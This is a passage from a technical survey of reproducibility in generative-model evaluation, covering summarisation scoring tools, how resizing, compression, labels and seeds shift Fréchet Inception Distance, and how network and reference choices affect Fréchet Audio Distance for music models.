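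CoTK's hash code for BLEU covers the reference sentences, which the current SacreBLEU signature omits, but readers can't recover the settings from the hash. Because CoTK computes the code from the tokenised references alone, a later correction to the scoring software would presumably not change it.

von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub*, describe Hugging Face's library of more than 50 metrics and other measurements. Each has its own version history and a page that explains its use and limits, and anyone can add a metric without review. Many of them call other people's packages, so an error in such a package carries over. A companion service runs the models as well and saves their predictions, which lets others rescore them later.

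*Repro* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) addresses another obstacle, getting other people's code to run at all. It packages the original code of more than 30 papers, most of them about evaluating text, in Docker images, which are copies of a complete software environment, including the operating system and library versions. This would prevent accidents like the silent installation of an old COMET version under Python 3.7, but old images may still fail on new graphics processors.

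| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| SacreROUGE | The program behind each metric | Settings and test data |
| CoTK | Tokenisation for BLEU; a check that data and settings match | Loading the data through CoTK; stating the settings in words |
| Evaluate | A versioned copy of each metric | Settings and any earlier preprocessing |
| Repro | The whole software environment | Settings, input texts and suitable hardware |

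None of these gained SacreBLEU's standing, and the reasons are partly guesswork. One likely reason is that a new tool had no official scores to match. Post could reproduce WMT's tables, so researchers who switched to SacreBLEU could still compare their scores with earlier results. The published scores on CNN / Daily Mail come from several packages, some with stemming and some without, so any default would make a new tool's scores incomparable with some of them.

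Timing probably mattered too. Post introduced SacreBLEU together with measurements that showed why people needed it. In summarisation, SacreROUGE appeared in 2020, but Grusky's test of the ROUGE packages came only in 2023. Until then, researchers had little reason to doubt a small, easily installed package that was presented as equivalent to ROUGE-1.5.5.

The tools also cover more than SacreBLEU did at first, when it computed only BLEU for machine translation. A library that serves many tasks can't standardize the scoring details for each. Schmidtová and colleagues also counted 283 metric names in their survey of papers from 2023, too many for one tool to cover.

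Scores also vary with the choice of reference, and a shared tool would not have removed that variation. *References Matter* (2025) ranked 20 summarisation systems repeatedly, each time drawing one human summary per article at random as the reference. The average agreement between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.56 for ROUGE-2, 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.86 for BLEURT. If everyone used the same reference file, everyone would get the same ranking, but other equally good human summaries might well have produced a different one.

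The highlights used as standard references for CNN / Daily Mail are also poor. When the researchers scored them against ten summaries that people had written for the purpose, the highlights ranked below almost all the systems' outputs on the word-overlap metrics.

*AllSummedUp* (2025) introduces another open-source framework for comparing summarisation metrics, partly in response to metrics that rely on language models. An extra space in the prompt can change these metrics' scores, and nobody can recompute the scores after a provider withdraws the model.

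### What authors report now

Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 110 papers from 2023 and found that authors named the software library for only 34.2% of the metrics used in INLG papers and 42.6% in ACL papers. Of the papers that used BLEU, 63.6% gave no implementation details, compared with 62.6% for ROUGE. SacreBLEU had been available for more than five years by then, which suggests that a good tool is not enough to fix the reporting.

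Few of these papers are about translation, where SacreBLEU is best known, so this doesn't show that SacreBLEU failed there. The surveyors also agreed only moderately (about 0.45 on a scale up to 1) when several of them labelled the same papers for this feature. Still, authors who write about other kinds of text evidently did not pick up the habit of reporting a metric's settings.

A newer count in *References Matter* covers summarisation papers from ACL, EMNLP and INLG in 2023 and 2024. ROUGE appears in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%, but these figures don't show whether the papers name the software they used. The appendix to *References Matter* reports more than most do, naming the package for each metric, listing eight ROUGE settings and printing the BERTScore string. But it calls its ROUGE software SacreROUGE's "python implementation", which leaves some doubt about which of the two versions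 the researchers ran, and it gives no SacreBLEU signature for the BLEU scores.

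## Fréchet Inception Distance for generated images

Image researchers agree on a metric far more than summarisation researchers do. Most papers on image generators report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, and many rest their main claim on it. This resembles machine translation before SacreBLEU, with one dominant metric, many copied scores and several programs that compute the metric differently. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) write in *The FID Lottery* that a shift of half a point reorders the rankings. Several choices that papers often don't report can change FID by at least that much.

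### From two sets of images to one number

FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better and identical sets score 0. The software first resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the size used to train the neural network Inception-V3. It then runs each image through this network, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2,048 numbers that the network computes one step before predicting a category serve as the image's embedding. The software fits a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, to the embeddings of each set and computes the distance between the two Gaussians.

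A mean and a covariance matrix (the spread of each feature and how the features vary together) describe a Gaussian completely. With μ and Σ for the real images, and μ̂ and Σ̂ for the generated ones, the formula is

FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^(1/2))

where Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the average images and the second compares the variety around the average.

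If the network produced only one number per image, the formula would shrink to

(μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1.2. The distance is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Most of it comes from the spread, since the generated images vary a little too much. A generator that produced the same picture every time would have a standard deviation of 0 and score at least 1, however good the picture was.

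The formula works on any embeddings, and music researchers use it on audio embeddings and call it Fréchet Audio Distance. It compares only means and covariances, and it doesn't measure whether an image matches a text prompt, which benchmarks such as GenEval test separately.

A translation system is tested on a fixed list of sentences, whereas an image generator starts from random noise, sometimes with a category label. The people computing FID therefore decide how many images to generate and of what. They also decide how to store and resize the images.

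### Resizing

To shrink a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 299, software must merge between three and four old pixels in each direction into one new pixel. A sound method averages all of them, so it covers a wider area the more it shrinks the picture. Pillow, the standard Python imaging library (also called PIL), does this. The common FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch called resizing functions that, by default, use a fixed number of neighbouring pixels and skip the rest. This causes aliasing, which makes fine detail such as hair look jagged and noisy.

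Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how this affects FID. They used portraits from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and 50,000 faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, all 1,024 pixels across. The first column of numbers gives the FID between two copies of the photographs, one shrunk with Pillow's bicubic method and the other with the method named in the row. The second gives the FID between the photographs, shrunk with Pillow's bicubic method, and the StyleGAN2 faces, shrunk with the row's method. In the third, both the photographs and the StyleGAN2 faces were shrunk with the row's method.

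| Resizing method | Photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, photographs resized by Pillow bicubic | StyleGAN2, same method for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

So the same images from one model can score 2.98 or 7.45, while recent methods on this dataset typically differed by less than 1 point. The 7.45 occurs only when the real and generated images are resized differently, which happens when one group shares precomputed statistics for the real photographs and another resizes its own outputs with a different library. If a researcher resizes both sets with the same method, the scores range only from 2.68 to 2.99.

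In the third column, the worse resizing methods give better scores. Parmar and colleagues think this is because careful resizing preserves more of the detail in which generated faces differ from real ones. Switching from Pillow's bicubic method to PyTorch's function lowers the FID by 8% on these portraits, 4% on cat pictures, and 12% on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art. Because the effect varies by dataset, there is, as with BLEU's tokenisers, no fixed correction that would convert one method's scores into the other's. The choice of method could also change which checkpoint of an image-editing model, or which of several training methods, scored best.

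Resizing can also change the reference images. Researchers often train on smaller versions of a dataset to save computing time, and each group may shrink the pictures differently. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on four versions of the FFHQ portraits, all reduced to 256 pixels, with three runs for each. Although they computed FID the same way each time, the average was 6.21 with Pillow's bicubic method, 5.13 with PyTorch's function and 4.82 with a method that shrinks images without averaging pixels. "FFHQ at 256 pixels" can therefore refer to different datasets, much as WMT's 2014 English–German test set came in two versions.

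### File formats

JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice, but Inception-V3 is sensitive to the change. Parmar and colleagues saved the 256-pixel portraits as JPEG files at Pillow's default quality of 75 and measured an FID of about 21 against lossless copies of the same portraits, compared with about 3 for StyleGAN2's generated faces. Converting the generator's raw output to 8-bit colour values changed FID by less than 0.01.

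Compression can also improve a score. Researchers collected the church pictures in LSUN, another standard dataset, as JPEG files. A StyleGAN2 model trained on these pictures scored 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues saved its outputs losslessly, and 3.48 when they saved them as JPEG at quality 87. The model had only partly learned to reproduce the traces of compression in the real pictures, so compressing its outputs made the two sets more alike. That would also explain why the best quality setting was 87 rather than 75, the quality of the originals.

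An author could improve the score by 13% this way without changing the model, much as aggressive tokenisation can raise BLEU. Compression only worsened the score on the portraits, which the collectors had stored losslessly. Parmar and colleagues recommend storing new datasets in a lossless format such as PNG.

### The number of images

FID is biased upward when it is computed from a limited number of images. In the one-number version, if both sets contain N images drawn from the same Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the true distance is 0, but the two sample means differ slightly by chance, and their squared difference averages 2/N. Squares can't be negative, so these errors add up instead of cancelling out across FID's 2,048 features and the roughly two million distinct entries of its covariance matrix.

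Chong and Forsyth proved in 2020 that the size of this bias depends on the model, so it can reverse the ranking of two generators even when both produce the same number of images. They proposed a corrected score, FID∞, obtained by computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite number of images.

*Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (Khan, 2026) reports FID at two sample sizes for a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in steps. The model was trained on the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and run for 25 steps. It scored 21.88 with 50,000 images and 24.37 with 10,000. If the bias is proportional to 1/N, as Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation assumes, these scores imply an FID of about 21.3 for unlimited images and a bias of about 0.6 with the usual 50,000. A second model with an FID of 21.5 for unlimited images and half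 as much bias would score 21.8 with 50,000 images and wrongly appear slightly better.

Most papers by convention use 50,000 images, which removes the largest part of the problem. Khan used 50,000 for two kinds of model, 25,000 for a third and 10,000 for a large grid of settings, but compared scores only within each group, so the different sample sizes don't undermine the conclusions. Copying all the scores into one table would create a false comparison.

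The number of denoising steps changes the images themselves. Khan's CIFAR-10 model scored 38.97 with 10 steps and 15.28 with 100. Papers usually report the number of steps, because their goal is often faster generation.

### Which categories the images show

In the most common benchmark, a model generates 50,000 pictures of ImageNet's categories at 256 pixels. Some researchers draw the category labels at random, and others request exactly 50 pictures of each category. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that published tables mixed the two methods. The paper's own generator, here called RAE, works on the embeddings of an existing vision network instead of on a compressed image. For a fair comparison, the paper scores RAE and several earlier models both ways. All the scores below use guidance, a technique that steers each picture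 during generation, usually towards its label.

| Model | Random labels | 50 images per category | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 2.06 | 1.95 | −5% |
| REPA | 1.42 | 1.29 | −9% |
| DDT | 1.40 | 1.26 | −10% |
| REPA-E | 1.26 | 1.15 | −9% |
| RAE | 1.28 | 1.13 | −12% |

Every model improves with balanced labels, and the order at the top changes. REPA-E is ahead of RAE by 0.02 with random labels and behind it by 0.02 with balanced ones. Comparing RAE's balanced-label score of 1.13 with REPA-E's random-label score of 1.26 would give RAE an apparent lead of 10%. Without guidance, RAE leads with both kinds of labels, scoring 1.60 against REPA-E's 1.83 with random labels and 1.51 against 1.70 with balanced ones.

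Balanced labels probably help because ImageNet is nearly balanced. Of its 1,000 categories, 895 contain exactly 1,300 training pictures, and the smallest has 732. Random labels typically give a category between 43 and 57 pictures, which shifts the generated set slightly away from the real one. The effect on FID is small, but so are the scores that researchers now compare. Zheng and colleagues add that the absolute value of FID means less as generated images get better.

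Zhang, Siarohin and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFlow*, found the same thing and put the gain at up to 10%. They treat random labels as standard and report balanced scores separately, though they think balanced labels may be more reasonable because they reduce the influence of chance. In their experience, drawing labels in ImageNet's own proportions also lowers FID. In one comparison, their AlphaFlow model scores 2.15 with random labels, while a version of MeanFlow, the method it extends, scores 2.16 with ImageNet's proportions. They disclose this difference in labels, which favours MeanFlow.

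Papers often quote scores from other papers without the explanations that came with them. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 2.11 for two-step generation, measured on balanced samples. Its table compares this with AlphaFlow's balanced score of 2.16 and MeanFlow's published score of 2.93, for models of the same size trained for 240 epochs (passes through the data). In the table, AlphaFlow appears to beat MeanFlow by 0.77.

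When Zhang and colleagues trained MeanFlow for 240 epochs, it scored 2.46 with random labels and 2.26 with balanced ones, so AlphaFlow's lead under equal conditions was 0.10. Of the apparent gap, 0.20 comes from the labels and 0.47 from the difference between the published model and the reproduction. Lin and colleagues disclose that their own samples are class-balanced, but the table does not show that the copied scores used different labels.

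Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed that FID falls when researchers match the mix of categories in the generated set to ImageNet's, even though the images look no better. For example, asking for exactly 50 pictures of each dog breed can lower the score without improving the generator.

### Training and sampling seeds

Researchers sometimes generate several sets of images from one trained model and report the spread of the scores. Like resampling test sentences in translation, this doesn't show whether training the model again would give the same result. Dufour and colleagues tested that for one family of diffusion models. They trained the same network on ImageNet 25 times with different seeds and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained model.

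The 250 scores range from 33.59 to 35.69, a gap of 2.1 points, or 6% of the average, even though only the seeds differed. (These scores are far above those in the tables because the network was medium-sized and ran without guidance.) Averaging the ten scores for each of the 25 models still gives values from 33.75 to 35.42. The standard deviation of these averages is 0.44, against 0.14 for repeated sampling from one model, so retraining changes FID 3.2 times as much as resampling. An error bar based on sampling alone therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

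Dufour and colleagues varied the random parts of training one at a time. Varying only the noise that training adds to the pictures at each step produced 77% of the full spread, varying only the starting weights produced 67%, and varying only the order of the pictures produced 51%. The effects overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. With all three fixed, the final weights still differed by 5% to 6% because graphics processors don't add numbers in the same order each time, but the scores varied less between models than between samples from one model. Authors who fix and publish their seeds can therefore make an FID nearly reproducible, although results from one seed don't show whether a method is better in general.

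The standard deviation of FID between training runs stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average across four model sizes and up to two million training steps, with a median of 1.3%. For the largest model, the luckiest run needed one million steps to reach the score that the unluckiest reached after two million. If a paper compares single runs and claims to train a model 1.3 times faster, the difference could be due to chance.

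When Dufour and colleagues searched for the best guidance strength for each pair of training and sampling seeds, the average FID fell to 7.4 and the relative spread to 0.67%. But 8 of the 25 models moved by at least five places in the ranking, so the best model without guidance may not be the best with it.

Dufour and colleagues advise readers to treat FID differences below about 2% as inconclusive, and authors to report error bars over several training runs. By that rule, RAE's FID of 1.13 is not conclusively better than REPA-E's 1.15. The 2% threshold comes from one model family on one benchmark and could differ elsewhere. Repeated training also takes a lot of compute. The study used about 100,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Authors without the compute for several runs could still apply the 2% threshold to their own claims.

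### Reporting the best score

Some authors generate images three times and report the lowest FID, a practice that goes back at least to the 2022 paper on EDM, a well-known diffusion model. The lowest of three random draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. Dufour and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.14 for repeated sampling, so the practice lowers the reported FID by about 0.12 points, or 0.3%. Choosing the best of three training runs would lower it by about 0.37 points, or 1%.

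The lowest of three scores can be compared with another lowest of three, but not with an average or a single score, and few tables show which kind each entry is. Dufour and colleagues also found that ranking their 25 models by the lowest of the ten scores gave a different order from ranking them by the average.

Choosing settings by FID can give larger gains. Lin and colleagues report each model at the training epoch with the best FID. Zheng and colleagues normally used a guidance strength of 1.5, but for their best result they searched for a better value, settled on 1.42, and used a different checkpoint of the small model that provides the guidance. Such tuning is normal, and both groups describe it openly, but they report the same FID that they used to choose the settings. In translation, researchers usually tune on one set of sentences and report the score on another.

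### Why none of the tools became the standard

Three programs could have standardized FID as SacreBLEU standardized BLEU. Parmar and colleagues released the first, clean-fid, together with their measurements. It resizes both sets of images with Pillow's bicubic method and includes precomputed statistics for common datasets. The second, torch-fidelity, is a PyTorch version of the original TensorFlow calculation that copies the old resizing so that the scores agree. The third is the evaluation code that OpenAI released with ADM, its 2021 diffusion model. It includes precomputed statistics for the real ImageNet images, so everyone who uses it compares with the same reference.

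| Tool | Agrees with the original FID calculation? | What it fixes | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean-fid | Not by default | Resizing, some reference statistics | Number of images, labels, file format, seeds |
| torch-fidelity | Yes, by design | Resizing and network | Reference images, number of images, labels, file format, seeds |
| ADM evaluation code | It keeps the old type of resizing | Resizing, ImageNet reference statistics | Number of images, labels, seeds |

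Clean-fid probably had limited success because, unlike SacreBLEU's, its scores were not comparable with earlier ones, and they were usually worse. When real and generated images are resized the same way, StyleGAN2's score rises from 2.75 with the old PyTorch function to 2.98 on portraits, and from 57.46 to 65.32 on MetFaces. Switching would make an author's model look worse against scores copied from earlier papers, which few authors would accept.

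The popularity of the ADM code, which preserves the old calculation, supports this explanation. Zheng and colleagues used it for their 2025 paper even though it needs TensorFlow, which no longer ran on their GPUs. They computed their best model's FID on the CPU instead.

But the explanation is incomplete. Clean-fid has modes that imitate the old TensorFlow and PyTorch programs, so researchers could have used it without giving up comparisons. Torch-fidelity agreed with the original from the start, yet it did not become the only tool either. Aliasing is also irrelevant to the most popular benchmark, ImageNet at 256 pixels, because those images must be enlarged to 299 pixels and aliasing arises only when software shrinks an image. Researchers working at that size had little reason to care about clean-fid's main improvement.

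The more important reason is probably that all three tools start from finished images. SacreBLEU also supplies the source sentences, which FID does not have. With the same ADM code and reference statistics, RAE scores 1.28 or 1.13 depending on the labels, a larger relative change than clean-fid's resizing causes on StyleGAN2's portraits. A tool could prevent this variation by supplying a fixed list of 50,000 labels.

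None of the three tools prints a signature like SacreBLEU's either. A useful FID signature would include the program and version, the resizing method, the reference statistics, the number of images and how the labels were chosen. The software can't determine some of these from the folder or file of images it is given, so the author would have to enter them, as with sacreCOMET, and could get them wrong.

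FID also lacked a yearly contest like WMT's, so no official scores existed for a tool to reproduce. Some authors rescore earlier models themselves. Zheng and colleagues could rescore SiT, REPA and REPA-E because the developers had released checkpoints. They could keep the published scores for VAR and MAR because those models already used balanced labels.

### Replacing FID

Some researchers want to abandon FID rather than standardise it. Stein and colleagues found in 2023 that FID rates diffusion models less favourably than human judges do, relative to other kinds of generator. They recommended replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a newer network trained on unlabelled pictures, which changes the embeddings but not the formula. Inception-V3 was trained to tell ImageNet categories apart, so a network trained differently might capture more of what people notice in a picture.

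CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes both parts. It takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and drops the assumption that they follow a Gaussian. Its distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity of pictures within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

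Here x and x′ are two real pictures, y and y′ are two generated ones, and k is a function that measures the similarity of their embeddings. If both sets come from the same source, the average similarity is the same among real pictures, among generated pictures, and between the two, so the distance is 0. Researchers can estimate this distance without FID's upward bias. The function k has a setting that controls how quickly similarity falls as embeddings move further apart, and papers would have to report this setting or adopt a standard value.

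The evidence that replacements for FID are more robust is mixed. They seem to be less sensitive to labels. When Zhang and colleagues switched the two-step MeanFlow model from random to balanced labels, its FID improved by 8% and its DINOv2 distance by only 2%, which they consider another reason to move away from FID.

When Dufour and colleagues repeated their analysis with DINOv2 embeddings, retraining with a new seed still changed the score more than resampling did. Inception and DINOv2 embeddings also ranked the 25 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94. Those models all came from one training recipe, so this doesn't show that the two embeddings would agree about different methods. AlphaFlow and the version of MeanFlow that Zhang and colleagues compared it with have nearly the same FID (2.15 and 2.16), but MeanFlow is clearly ahead on the DINOv2 distance,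 at 93.4 against 96.8.

New embeddings don't remove the resizing problem, because every embedding network takes images of a certain size. Parmar and colleagues tested the Kernel Inception Distance, which applies the maximum mean discrepancy to Inception's embeddings. For the StyleGAN2 portraits, it rose from 0.51 to 5.15 (in thousandths) when the generated faces were resized with PyTorch and the photographs with Pillow. A mismatch would presumably affect CMMD too, so its users also need a shared implementation.

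The main argument for keeping FID is similar to the one for BLEU. Dufour and colleagues attribute FID's dominance partly to a decade of comparable numbers, and a researcher who reports only CMMD cannot compare results with them. They also cite Chong and Forsyth's argument that model rankings remain consistent under suitable conditions.

Those old scores are more useful for comparing models when the differences are large. In the table by Lin and colleagues, the scores of one-step generators that use the same compressed image format range from 34.24 down to 2.38, and no choice of labels or seeds would explain that progress. Among the best recent models, differences of a few hundredths are smaller than the effects of labels, and probably of training seeds, so their scores are much less comparable than they look.

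Papers can report FID and the DINOv2 distance side by side, as Zhang and colleagues do. Reporting FID keeps results comparable with older papers, and the DINOv2 distance adds a check on small differences. Computing both takes little extra work once the images exist.

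## Music generation: unreleased models and the Fréchet Audio Distance

Image researchers can often rerun a rival's model, as Zheng and colleagues did for their FID table, because many developers publish checkpoints. The researchers who built the first convincing text-to-music models could do this less often. In early 2023, Google researchers described two models, MusicLM and Noise2Music, but did not release the weights of either. When Meta researchers compared their own model, MusicGen, with both a few months later, they had to copy those models' scores from Google's papers.

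### What the Fréchet Audio Distance leaves open

The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) applies FID's formula to embeddings that a neural network computes from sound, so lower scores are again better. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Fréchet Audio Distance* to evaluate programs that clean up damaged music recordings. When they distorted music artificially, FAD had a correlation of 0.52 with listeners' judgements, compared with 0.39 for the best older measure. They didn't test it on newly generated music.

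The formula works with different networks, and each takes audio in its own format. The usual choice, VGGish, learned to classify the sounds in YouTube videos. It takes mono audio at 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements per second, and processes just under a second at a time. Audio at that rate can't contain frequencies above 8 kHz, so VGGish misses a cymbal's highest frequencies. Mono input also loses the left and right positions of instruments. One version of CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with descriptions, takes mono audio at 48 kHz in 10-second pieces. One version of EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, takes stereo at 48 kHz.

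Clip length matters too. VGGish produces about ten embeddings from a 10-second clip, but that version of CLAP produces only one, so "number of samples" can mean clips or pieces of clips. Longer music must be cut to match the length of the reference clips. In *Noise2Music*, Huang, Park and colleagues (2023) generated 30 seconds of music for each description and scored only the middle 10 seconds, so bad beginnings and endings didn't affect the score.

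Finally, researchers choose the real recordings. Most text-to-music papers in this period used MusicCaps, a dataset released with *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023). It pairs 5,521 ten-second clips from YouTube with descriptions by professional musicians. The model generates music from the descriptions, and the clips serve as the reference.

### The MusicGen comparison, row by row

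*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) compares three sizes of MusicGen with four other models on MusicCaps. It reports FAD, computed with Google's official program and VGGish, and listeners' ratings of overall clip quality from 1 to 100. The paper gives the source of each number. The table leaves out a MusicGen version that also takes a melody as input.

| Model | FAD | Listeners' rating | Source of the FAD score | What the model's developers released |
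|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riffusion | 14.8 | 79.3 | Computed from the released weights | Weights and code |
| Mousai | 7.5 | 76.1 | Retrained on MusicGen's training data | Code |
| MusicLM | 4.0 | 80.5 | Copied from Agostinelli and colleagues | Test set, examples and a public demo |
| Noise2Music | 2.1 | none | Copied from Huang and colleagues | Selected examples |
| MusicGen, 300 million parameters | 3.1 | 78.4 | Computed by its developers | Weights and code |
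| MusicGen, 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 80.7 | Computed by its developers | Weights and code |
| MusicGen, 3.3 billion | 3.8 | 84.8 | Computed by its developers | Weights and code |

The scores for Riffusion, Mousai and MusicGen are comparable because one team computed them in the same way. Outsiders can also rerun Riffusion and MusicGen. The Mousai score is for a model with Mousai's design trained on MusicGen's data. This is a fair way to compare designs, but readers can learn little from it about the model that Mousai's own developers trained. Outsiders can't exactly repeat the training on MusicGen's data, because the data include 10,000 tracks from Meta's internal collection.

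Nobody outside Google can check the MusicLM and Noise2Music scores. Both teams withheld their models, citing risks that included the misappropriation of creative work. Publishing the scored clips would have been enough, since anyone could then have rescored them with any network. One ten-second clip for each of the 5,521 descriptions adds up to about 15 hours of audio, or less than 2 gigabytes of uncompressed mono sound at 16 kHz. A fixed set of clips also carries less risk of misuse than a model, although individual clips might still copy training music.

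All three papers report a VGGish score for Riffusion on MusicCaps, which gives a rough idea of how much the two companies' measurements differed. The score is 13.4 in both Google papers and 14.8 in the paper by Copet and colleagues. The papers don't explain the gap. Possible causes include random sampling, how clips were handled, the VGGish software and reference clips that were no longer online.

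Nobody can correct the copied scores without knowing why the two Riffusion scores differ. If Meta's procedure raises every score by the same proportion, Noise2Music's 2.1 becomes about 2.4, which is still better than every MusicGen model's score. If the procedure adds the same 1.4 points to every score, Noise2Music gets about 3.6, which is worse than the scores of the two smaller MusicGen models. MusicLM's 4.0 and the largest MusicGen model's 3.8 also differ by much less than the two Riffusion scores do, so their order isn't meaningful.

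The MusicLM row also combines two different models. The score of 4.0 comes from the model in Google's paper, whose training music included singing, while the listeners' rating of 80.5 comes from the model behind Google's public demo, which produced only instrumental music. Copet and colleagues disclose this and used only instrumental examples in the listening study, but readers won't see that explanation if the row is copied into another table without it.

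Noise2Music also has two versions. The one that generates sound waves directly scored 2.134. The one that first generates a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) scored 3.840, level with the largest MusicGen. The MusicGen table includes only the better score, 2.134.

FAD is a poor guide to quality even in the comparable rows. Among the MusicGen models, FAD gets worse with size while listeners' ratings improve. Copet and colleagues suspect that the reference set is the cause, since many MusicCaps descriptions call the recording noisy, and a model that makes cleaner music may score worse against such recordings. When they used their own held-out tracks as the reference, FAD improved with size, from 0.96 to 0.86 to 0.82, but listeners this time rated the middle model highest.

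### Changing the network or the reference set

Google researchers computed FAD with more than one network, and the results differ a lot. Agostinelli and colleagues compared MusicLM with Mubert, a service that assembles music from sounds made by musicians. MusicLM scored far better with VGGish (4.0 against 9.6), but the two were nearly level with TRILL, a network trained on speech (0.44 against 0.45). The ranking can also change, as when Noise2Music's spectrogram version scored slightly better than MusicLM with VGGish (3.84 against 4.0) but worse with TRILL (0.47 against 0.44).

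Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, examined both choices. They used GPT-4, a language model, to label the recording quality implied by each MusicCaps description. It rated 39% low and 1% high, and most of the other descriptions didn't mention quality. Some clips were music tutorials. Closeness to MusicCaps is therefore weak evidence of good sound, so they assembled two alternative reference sets: FMA-Pop, with 4,230 popular songs from a free online archive, and MusCC, with 289 professionally mixed tracks.

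They also computed FAD for single songs, which shows what kinds of music score well with a given network and reference set. With VGGish and MusicCaps, the common choice at the time, four of the five worst-scoring clips were bagpipe music, so a model could get a worse score for generating good bagpipe music. With one version of CLAP, the five best clips were all Western pop and rock when the reference set was MusCC, but included jazz and Latin music when it was FMA-Pop.

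Ten listeners at Microsoft then rated 300 excerpts, some real and some generated by MusicGen, MusicLM and Mubert. FAD with VGGish didn't correlate well with their ratings of sound quality or musical quality. The CLAP networks gave the best correlations, and FAD seemed to predict ratings of musical quality better with MusCC as the reference set than with MusicCaps. The panel was small and came from one company, but the networks ranked similarly when Gui and colleagues used the GPT-4 labels instead.

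*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026) explains why FAD scores differ between networks by testing which distortions each network fails to detect. Jeong applied the same distortions to thousands of recordings of speech and everyday sounds and computed FAD with six networks. When the noise was louder than the recording, the score reached 148.8 with EnCodec and barely 1.0 with CLAP. A FAD score is therefore almost meaningless unless the network is named.

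The networks also differ after adjusting for scale. Whisper, a speech recogniser, responded strongly to recordings that Jeong had cut into pieces and shuffled, but only weakly to noise and other damage to the sound. EnCodec did the opposite. Raising the pitch by one semitone, which many listeners would accept as natural variation, affected VGGish nine times as much as Whisper. Jeong didn't test music or collect listeners' ratings, so the study doesn't show which network is best for music.

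### A test set that shrinks

MusicCaps consists of descriptions and YouTube links, not audio, so researchers have to download the clips from YouTube, where videos disappear. *LLark* (2023), a paper on a language model that answers questions about music, warns that different authors therefore have different subsets of the dataset.

 Most of the clips are still there. *Training-Efficient Text-to-Music Generation with State-Space Modeling* (2026) reports retrieving 5,367 of the 5,521.

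A loss of under 3% probably changes FAD very little, unless the missing clips differ from the rest, for example because record companies had them removed. How a paper then selects its clips can matter more. The 2026 paper left out descriptions that mention vocals, then drew 200 clips at random for its 10-second test and 50 for its 25-second test. With so few clips, FAD's upward bias is a bigger problem than the 154 missing videos.

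Other test sets have lost more. AudioCaps, a collection of described everyday sounds, officially has 975 test clips, but the paper on ImageBind, a multimodal embedding model, used 796. *Omni-SID* (2026), a paper on recommendation and retrieval, fixes a list of the clips still available, documents the exclusions and reruns every baseline on that list. It shows the older 796-clip result only as background. This approach works only if outsiders can run the baselines or at least get their saved outputs. Without either, the published MusicLM score stays tied to the clips that Google had in 2023.

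### What the scoring tools fix

SacreBLEU can download its references because WMT publishes them as text. Music tools can rarely distribute copyrighted recordings, but they can distribute the mean and covariance of the recordings' embeddings, which are all FAD needs from the reference set.

Stability AI's *stable-audio-metrics* (2024) supplies stored reference statistics and comes closest to SacreBLEU's design. The user generates one clip for each of the 5,521 MusicCaps descriptions and names each file after its YouTube clip. The program converts the clips to the right sampling rate and number of channels, computes embeddings at 48 kHz with a network called OpenL3, and compares them with the stored statistics, so it doesn't matter if some of the YouTube videos have been deleted. The statistics work only for OpenL3, so anyone who prefers another network still needs the recordings. Scores are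 comparable with those of Stability AI's Stable Audio model only if the user keeps all the settings in the examples.

Gui and colleagues released fadtk, which offers many networks and prepares the audio for each. It can also correct for the number of samples by extrapolation, as FID∞ does for images. Users choose the network and the reference, and according to the documentation, they should report both, along with the number and length of the clips.

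*VERSA* (Shi, Shim and colleagues, 2024) combines 65 metrics for speech, music and other audio in one package, with 729 variants, including 11 of FAD. Most of the metrics are for speech. Researchers often test generated speech by transcribing it with a speech recogniser and measuring the word error rate against the intended text. VERSA offers seven versions of this test with the Whisper recogniser alone, so papers that report a word error rate need to name the recogniser, just as papers that report FAD need to name the network.

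| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| stable-audio-metrics | Network, sampling rate, channels, descriptions and reference statistics | Generating every clip and keeping the example settings |
| fadtk | Audio format for each network; optional correction for sample size | Network, reference set, number and length of clips |
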